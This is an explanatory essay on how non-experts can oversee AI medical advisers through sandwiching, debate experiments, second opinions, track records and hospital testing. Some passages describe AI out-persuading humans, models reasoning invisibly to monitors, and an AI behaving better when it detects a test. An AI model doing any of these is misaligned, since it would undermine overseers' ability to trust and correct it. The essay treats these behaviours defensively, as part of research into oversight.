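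Hubinger would have preferred researchers to try to make GPT-3 truthful rather than useful for medicine, since he expected most of the medical work to teach them little about anything else. Cotra replied that a project about honesty would probably end up correcting errors that people could already see for themselves. She was interested in cases where the model could add to what its supervisors knew. Hubinger said this made him more favourable to the idea, though he still expected a lot of wasted engineering.

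After publication, another commenter gave an 80% chance that nobody would find a general solution to sandwiching without a major conceptual advance. Cotra answered that few people had yet worked on the problem, so nobody knew whether it was easy or hard. The commenter replied that people had long faced very similar problems, such as drawing up a contract. A business owner knows what the business needs and a lawyer knows the law, but even after centuries of practice, an owner who also knows the law will usually get a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. Medicine divides knowledge in a similar way, since the woman with diabetes knows about her hands and her home and her physician knows about insulin. But patients and physicians often choose a reasonable treatment together, so partial solutions can still be useful.

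Another objection was that GPT-3 might have absorbed sound and unsound medical claims without being able to tell them apart. It would then have no good advice to give, and only an outside source of truth could help. This doubt was reasonable in 2021, but it is much less plausible for later models, which could hardly have diagnosed so many unpublished cases without separating good medical claims from bad ones.

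One commenter pointed out that experts can disagree about moral questions without either side being mistaken, so the experiment has no correct answer to aim for. Another thought medical advice mostly avoids this problem because people agree on how to judge it. That is roughly true of diagnosis but less true of treatment decisions.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested a simplified version of sandwiching. They discussed medical advice only as an illustration. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each story question, too little time to read the story. They could chat with an Anthropic model that made frequent mistakes, and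 could restart the conversation at any time.

| Who answered | Examination questions (% correct) | Story questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

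People using the model clearly outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. The experiment was easier than real sandwiching, though. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Each task also had only 100 questions and five participants. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best unaided performer on each of the two tasks because that person already did better than the model.

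According to their notes, the participants came to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and facts before mentioning the question, so that an early wrong answer would not influence them. On the examination questions, they also presented each option as a separate true-or-false statement, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

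These checks did not stop people from accepting confident errors. One question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant asked the model about two of the options in separate conversations. The model firmly rejected the correct answer, authoritarian leadership, and the participant chose democratic leadership. Restarting a conversation can reveal an answer that the model made up on the spot, but not a mistake it makes every time. In this case the replies did conflict on a detail. One ranked democratic leadership first and the other ranked "participative" leadership above it, but the participant either missed this or thought it unimportant.

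Using the model also made people overconfident. On the examination questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, and about 16 of those 84 answers were wrong.

### Supervising the model or deferring to it

A person could get most of these gains without any skill at supervision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that some participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation shows how well this would have worked. Suppose people knew a share k of the examination answers and guessed among four options on the others. Their unaided score of 57.2% then gives

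k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572

so k is about 0.43. If they had instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57.2% of those questions, they would have scored

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The participants actually scored 75.4%. The calculation overestimates the score from deferring to the model if, as is likely, questions that people find hard are also harder for the model. But it shows that the participants could have scored this well without catching any of the model's mistakes. For the story questions, the same calculation predicts 72%, and the participants scored 76.8%. They may have beaten that prediction because they could ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the story.

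Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about examination questions and found that people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the finding gives little reason to think that cross-examination produced the gains.

They then ran their own experiment with 192 people, using questions that few participants could answer unaided. Each person received four questions with two possible answers, one each on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. Anyone who had copied all its answers would have scored 75%.

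The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants gave the right answer to 72 of these. But they must also have rejected its answer on about 100 of the 576 questions it got right. The 72 correct answers also overstate how well participants caught mistakes, because in 20 of those cases the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 conversations, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from what the model told them.

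Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more likely to be right when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and the probabilities they stated were somewhat worse. In a second experiment, people could check a model's long answers by searching online, and one group also had the model's guidance on how to do this. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

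These results agree with a 2024 review of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues cite. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone, and this was typical when the AI was better than the person. The physicians who scored below GPT-4 while using it are another example. An overseer can improve on a better-informed adviser's accuracy only if her objections are right more often than the answers she objects to.

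### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to make such objections more accurate. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. In the full version, developers also train the copies to win, so each benefits from finding the other's mistakes. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If a false case rests on ten claims, a judge working alone has to examine all ten, but in a debate the opponent can tell her which one to examine.

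Suppose the woman with diabetes asks two copies of a model to debate which type she has. One argues for type 2, which is far more common at her age and often stops responding to tablets. The other argues for the autoimmune form because a laboratory found the relevant antibodies in her blood in March. The first might reply that many healthy people have a trace of these antibodies. The second can then direct her to the normal range on the laboratory report. She can see without medical training that her result is many times higher, and the case for type 2 now looks much weaker.

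The debate may then move to whether she will need four injections a day within a year. One side cites a trial in which most patients did. The other objects that those patients were in their forties and that the disease progresses more slowly in older people. She can't check this, so if it decides the debate, she will probably choose whichever side sounds more sensible. An argument can also be so long that neither side can find the flaw, which theorists call an obfuscated argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) mentions a modified form of debate from 2025 meant to deal with this problem. Whatever the form of debate, her arthritis wouldn't come up unless she had told the debaters about it.

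### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

Early results depended on whether the judge had something to check. Carro and colleagues report that short debates about the QuALITY stories did not make judges more accurate in 2022. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had more success when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in consultancy came from advisers obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a strong reason to bring up.

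In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. When a single adviser argued alone, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate because, as Recchia and colleagues explain, the judges agreed with them more often. Later that year Kenton and colleagues tested debate on many more tasks and found that it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on.

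A patient's records could serve as the text in a medical debate, as the antibody report did. But most of a model's medical knowledge comes from its training, so the judge has no text to check it against.

### Debates before lay judges in 2025 and 2026

The debates closest to medical advice concerned COVID-19. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and 34 who were sceptical of it. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for a side the researchers had assigned, which was correct about half the time.

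Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with no hidden text. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. The table gives judges' accuracy before and after each procedure, where guessing would score 50%.

| Subject and procedure | Before | After |
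|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology, debate with several judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies, but a single adviser did not. In the COVID-19 study, debate helped sceptics about as much as people who accepted the consensus. Most worryingly, when an adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of the judges who began with the right answer still had it at the end.

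The final scores are still low. The percentages in Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment work out to 53 correct answers out of 92, not clearly better than guessing. Debate mostly brought people who had started out misinformed back to about chance accuracy. In the COVID-19 study, judges' stated confidence after a debate had a Brier score of 0.231, better than the 0.335 with a single adviser but only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Confident judges were nonetheless right more often. In the science debates, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among the quarter or so of judges who were at least 85% confident.

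The single adviser in these experiments is also a weak standard of comparison for a patient, because a model that she consults is usually trying to give the right answer and often succeeds. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how a better adviser would have done. Judges reached the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for it and 37% of the time when the adviser argued against it. If an adviser is right with probability p, the judges' expected accuracy is therefore

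0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

By this estimate, judges would have matched debate's 70% with an adviser who was right about 70% of the time. With an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would have scored about 79%, and anyone who simply believed the adviser would have scored 90%. The estimate assumes that people would respond the same way to a reliable adviser, but they might learn to trust it more.

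The science debates support the same conclusion. GPT-5.2, one of the weaker judges, picked the true statement 85% of the time when the researchers simply asked it. A person who had copied its answers would have done far better than the people who judged debates. Debate is therefore most useful to someone with good reason to doubt the adviser, such as the adviser having something to sell or a record of mistakes on similar questions. Someone whose adviser is nearly always right may be less accurate judging a debate than accepting the adviser's answer.

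These studies also don't show how debate would work for one patient's treatment. The COVID-19 claims were general statements with known answers, and only a quarter of the questions in Recchia and colleagues' experiment were about medicine. None of the judges was choosing between treatments for their own illness.

### Handing the judging to another model

Carro and colleagues found that patients who struggle to judge a debate would not reliably benefit from asking another model to decide. Hearing a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Human judges did best when their votes were combined, but expanding a panel of models from three to seven did not significantly improve its results.

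Discussion among the models could make matters worse. In panels of copies of one model, judges tended to switch to the majority's answer, and those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than incorrect ones. In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed. This gives patients some reason to consult models from different companies, although models that share training data can also share mistakes.

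Supervision gets harder as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four games in which a weaker system oversaw a stronger one. For the same gap in ability, debate succeeded more often than the other methods, but every method's success rate fell as the stronger system improved.

### Persuasion and reasoning that nobody can see

AI's persuasiveness makes it harder to judge an AI adviser by its arguments. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A patient who finds a model's case more convincing than her physician's has therefore learned little about which of them is right. Debate partly corrects for this because both sides are equally skilled,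 but a model and a physician are not evenly matched.

The other finding is about the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading it. If the woman asks a model why it recommends four injections, its explanation may leave out what actually produced the recommendation. She can still check the evidence it cites, such as an antibody result, because whether that evidence is sound doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

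## How an overseer without medical training could check an AI adviser

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other, without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, including credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is worth much less when one adviser is an AI that claims to surpass every human expert.

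### Goldman's five kinds of evidence, applied to an AI

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which only experts can assess, and exoteric ones, which a novice can also assess. The woman with diabetes can't judge how fast her disease will progress, but she can read the normal range on a laboratory report. Most steps in a medical argument are esoteric, so Goldman suggests also watching how the experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of expertise, because skilled debaters can give them without knowing much. Language models can also produce such answers without expertise in the subject.

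Appraisals by specialists can show that an AI is competent, but specialists may not recognise advice that is better than their own.

In discussing interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company that sells an AI model profits when patients trust it, and the model's training text includes research that drug companies paid for. Physicians can have financial interests too. Knowing about an interest helps the woman decide which claims to check more carefully, but it doesn't show her which adviser is right.

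Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can assess one because a statement that only experts can judge today can become one that anyone can check later. In 2000, most people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see the answer. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy. The evidence is stronger when the question has many possible answers, such as which of thousands of medicines will help, because a lucky guess is then unlikely.

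A track record is also the evidence that holds up best when an AI claims to surpass all experts, because its predictions can come true even if no expert agrees with them. But Goldman concedes that novices can rarely get one. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later and more pessimistic critique, questions whether novices who try to weigh up rival experts will reliably reach a better justified judgment.

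### How much a second opinion adds

The woman can check whether other advisers agree by putting her question to several AI models, which takes a few minutes. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are and however reliable he is. A second adviser's agreement is evidence only if that adviser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

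Two advisers might each be right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the woman has autoimmune diabetes. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree they are right 0.81/0.82 = 98.8% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree but are right only 90% of the time, so the second opinion adds nothing.

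Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two advisers with error rates p₁ and p₂ both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each is wrong 10% of the time and ρ is 0.3, both are wrong 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were uncorrelated. When they agree, they are right 95.8% of the time.

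Choosing models from different companies helps only modestly. Gorbett and colleagues used signals inside 15 open models to infer which claims each accepted. With one method, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example, the lower correlation would raise the accuracy of two agreeing advisers only from 95.2% to 96.1%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may be worse among the leading models of 2026. Gorbett and colleagues also cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes'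 worth of independent information.

A physician would probably share fewer of a model's errors than a second model would, unless the physician consulted the first model before answering. A laboratory test is an even better check, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the medical literature.

The woman can also ask a model about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations and see whether it accepts both, much as Bowman and colleagues' participants did. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the questions.

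### One disagreement, step by step

Suppose the woman's physician has recorded type 2 diabetes and recommends one injection a day. The model's assessment is that she has the autoimmune form, and it recommends four a day. She should not change her insulin while she checks, because a wrong dose can be dangerous within hours.

She should begin by giving both advisers the same facts, since they may disagree only because they know different things. The physician now sees the antibody result, and the model learns about the arthritis in her hands. Suppose the physician accepts the new diagnosis but still thinks one injection is enough for now, while the model still recommends four and suggests that her daughter give the extra ones. They now disagree only about treatment. The woman can split the model's case into claims that she can check in different ways, and do the same with her physician's:

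| Kind of claim | The model's version | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A trial found that most patients like her needed mealtime insulin within a year | The published trial |
| Fact | Her antibody level is many times the normal limit | The laboratory report |
| Probability | On one injection a day, she has an 80% chance of missing her blood sugar target in three months | A blood test in three months |
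| Value | Better control is worth three more injections a day | Her own preferences |

**Sources and facts.** She should read the trial itself rather than rely on the model's summary. Without medical training, she can check whether the trial exists, whether its results match the summary, and whether its patients were like her, for instance in age. She can't tell which trials the model left out, so she should ask her physician, or a second model instructed to argue the other side, for the best evidence against four injections.

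**Dated predictions.** She asks both advisers for the probability that she will miss her target on one injection a day, and writes down their answers, the target and the date of the test. Suppose the model's answer is 80% and the physician's is 40%. Their Brier scores (squared errors, where lower is better) will be 0.04 and 0.36 if she misses the target, or 0.64 and 0.16 if she meets it.

One such result proves little, because even if 80% is exactly right, the physician will get the better score one time in five. Over ten unrelated predictions like this one, the physician would come out ahead only about 3% of the time and tie about 9% of the time. Ten blood sugar readings from the same week wouldn't count as unrelated, because they tend to rise and fall together. She also can't score the model's prediction about four injections unless she takes them.

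**An independent specialist.** The woman can have both plans typed in the same format, without saying who proposed them, and send them to a diabetes specialist who has not heard her physician's opinion. The specialist needs all the facts, including her arthritis. She should ask which plan the specialist prefers, whether either is dangerous, and what finding would change the specialist's mind. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of clinical second opinions, lists eight criteria the specialist could use, including whether the plan is factually correct, covers plausible alternatives, gives specific and justified steps, and includes instructions in case the patient gets worse.

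A single specialist's rating is not very reliable. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated health summaries for harm without knowing how the researchers had produced them. The reliability of their average harm rating was 0.416. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one physician's rating would have a reliability of only about 0.15. This figure may be low partly because the summaries differed little in how harmful they were, but the woman should still give more weight to the specialist's reasons than to the preference itself.

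The value claim is for her to decide. A more accurate adviser could tell her more precisely what she would gain from the extra injections, but not how much she should mind having them.

### A blinded trial in a single patient

When physicians are unsure which treatment suits a patient, they often try one and see what happens. *Me's me and you's you*, a study of patients' views, lists several things that can mislead them: the placebo effect, the natural course of the illness, the preferences of both patient and clinician, and their wish not to disappoint each other. A single-patient trial, or n-of-1 trial, guards against these. The patient alternates between two treatments in random order, usually with at least three periods on each, and ideally neither she nor her clinicians know which one she is taking.

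N-of-1 trials are suitable when the condition is chronic and stable, the treatments start and stop working quickly, and the results can be measured objectively, according to *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022). That review traces their use in clinical medicine to a patient with severe asthma whom Guyatt and colleagues described in 1986. *Exploring the Potential for Collaborative Use of an App-Based Platform* notes that the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranks such trials as "level 1" evidence of whether a treatment benefits a particular patient.

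Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, ran 200 of these trials in people who had stopped or were considering stopping statins, which lower cholesterol, because of muscle symptoms. Each person was to take a statin for three two-month periods and identical dummy tablets for three others. They rated their symptoms from 0 to 10 only in the last week of each period, so that the effects of the previous tablets would have worn off. On average, symptoms were no worse on the statin (a difference of −0.11 points, confidence interval −0.36 to 0.14).

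Of the 113 people who finished and discussed their results, 17 scored at least one point worse on the statin. An adviser who blamed the statin for everyone's symptoms would have been wrong about most of them. Some of the 17 may also have scored worse by chance. Even if a tablet does nothing, the three periods on it will be the three worst about one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three periods out of six.

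The trials took a year, and 43% of the participants did not complete them. Of those who got their results, 88% found them helpful, but it is less clear that single-patient trials improve health. Samuel and colleagues found 12 studies that compared single-patient trials with usual care. Eight had published results, and only one of these showed a benefit on its main outcome. In that study, whether patients got a single-patient trial or usual care depended on which clinic they attended, not on chance. Most of the studies were small, so they could easily have missed a benefit.

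The woman's insulin would be difficult to test with this method, although Samuel and colleagues name diabetes as a suitable condition. Autoimmune diabetes gets worse with time, so whichever plan she tried later could look worse. Hiding the plan from her would require dummy injections at mealtimes, and someone would have to give them all. The test might still be possible with a glucose sensor, short periods and a diabetes team in charge. It would be much easier to test whether one of her tablets was making her feel sick.

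### How a hospital could test the adviser

A hospital can collect a track record far faster than one patient can. It should use real cases from every suitable patient over some period, so that nobody can pick the cases that favour one side. The AI and the physicians should get the same information, and the hospital should store their answers before anyone knows the outcome. Specialists then grade the answers in random order and a common format, without knowing who wrote them. Before the test starts, the hospital should write down what counts as a serious error, how it will handle missing answers, and what result would show that the AI is better.

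Specialists will sometimes disagree about which answer is right. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that the share of physicians' scores for the same answer that fell within a set margin of each other ranged from 67% on one set of diagnostic cases to 95% on a set of management cases. If specialists disagree about a diagnosis, the hospital can wait for a biopsy or another decisive test. To settle a disagreement about treatment, it would have to assign patients to the two plans at random and compare how they fared, which it could do only if the specialists considered both plans acceptable. If the hospital uses an LLM judge to save time, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* advises reporting the model's version, its instructions and how well it agrees with physicians.

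The test also needs enough cases. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and physicians 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of cases needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the AI and the physicians answer the same cases, about 300 cases are enough when their errors are unrelated, and about 155 are enough when exactly one of them is right in only 20% of cases. These figures include only cases with a settled answer, so a hospital that can settle half its cases needs twice as many.

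Serious errors need a separate calculation because they are rare. If an adviser makes one in a share p of patients, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, which is close to 3/n for large n. A clean record over 98 patients, the number who kept their appointments in the AMIE study, is therefore compatible with a serious error in about 3% of patients. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, a hospital would need about 3,000 patients without a serious error. The same calculation applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 20 of the 98 patients had diabetes, a clean record among them would be compatible with a rate of 14%. If the woman has asked her model ten questions without noticing a serious error, the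 rate could still be as high as 26%.

These limits hold only if someone would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. The woman's check would probably not count as thorough, since some of the ten answers may have contained errors she couldn't recognise.

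### Four hard cases

A hospital that sees three patients a year with a rare disease would need almost a century to collect 290 cases. Pooling cases from many hospitals helps, but an AI's good record on common illnesses is a poor substitute for those cases, because success on one kind of problem only weakly predicts success on another. Diagnosis is often easier to check than treatment, since many rare diseases have a decisive genetic or laboratory test. A patient can ask the AI which test would prove its diagnosis wrong. For treatment, Hawksworth, Chatters and colleagues (2024), in *A methodological review of randomised n-of-1 trials*, note that single-patient trials may suit rare conditions because so few patients are available for larger trials.

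**Slow outcomes.** Insulin changes blood sugar within days, but diabetes may take ten years to damage the eyes or kidneys. By then, the model that gave the advice will be out of date. A hospital can instead give a new model the early records of past patients and ask it to predict what happened to them, as long as those records were never public. This tests its forecasts but doesn't show how the patients would have done on treatments they never received. To judge those treatments, the hospital has to use an early sign such as blood sugar, and improving that sign may not prevent the damage.

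**A correct AI that every expert rejects.** In this case the unlabelled comparison gives the wrong answer, because the specialist will prefer the physician's plan. The AI's overall accuracy isn't enough to show that it is right either. Suppose a panel of experts is right on 98% of the yes-or-no questions on which it is unanimous, and an AI is right on 90% of them, with independent errors. The AI will be right and the panel wrong on 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of questions, and the reverse will happen on 0.1 × 0.98 = 9.8%. So when the AI contradicts the whole panel, it is right only about 16% of the time. If its accuracy were 99%, it would be right about 67% of the time.

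A patient would therefore be right to believe an AI that surpasses all experts, even when they all disagree with it, but she can't know that an AI is this good without a record of how earlier disagreements of this kind turned out. Until a hospital has collected one, she should usually side with the experts, though this will sometimes mean rejecting correct advice. She can make an exception when the AI's idea is safe, cheap and quick to test. For example, a blood test that every expert thinks is pointless costs little and could show that the AI was right.

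**The AI might behave better when it detects a test.** Tidy written cases and multiple-choice questions are easy to recognise as tests, so they would make such an AI look better than it is. The hospital should grade a random sample of the AI's answers to ordinary questions. If it chooses the sample only after the AI has answered, the AI can't tell which answers someone will check. This protects against the AI behaving differently in tests, but not against rare failures. If something goes badly wrong in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time.

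### Does this bring the experts back?

A believer in medical AI might object that asking specialists to grade an AI that is better than every physician can only hold it back. Emanuel and Khosla expect AI alone to outperform physicians who use it. According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), they suggest that physicians should perhaps eventually stay out of the AI's work altogether, and Emanuel says that they are forecasting four years ahead. epocrates reports that reluctance to follow algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly expert decision-makers.

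Their argument works against giving physicians a veto over an AI's advice, but the procedure gives physicians a smaller role. A specialist who doesn't know which plan came from the AI can't mark it down for that reason, and where outcomes are available, they take precedence over the specialist's judgment. Even an AI that surpasses every expert could prove it by being right about disputed cases more often than the experts who graded it. Patients could then rely on its record without asking a specialist each time. Goldman describes a similar route for trusting human experts. Once results have shown that a few experts are reliable, novices can reasonably trust others whom those experts trained or recommend.

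Experts would still help produce the record by running the antibody test, examining the biopsy and deciding whether a patient went into hospital because of her diabetes. The woman would have to trust them to report results competently and honestly, but that takes less trust than relying on them to know the best treatment. Where there is never a clear outcome, though, expert opinion remains the only standard, and an AI that was better than the experts couldn't show it.
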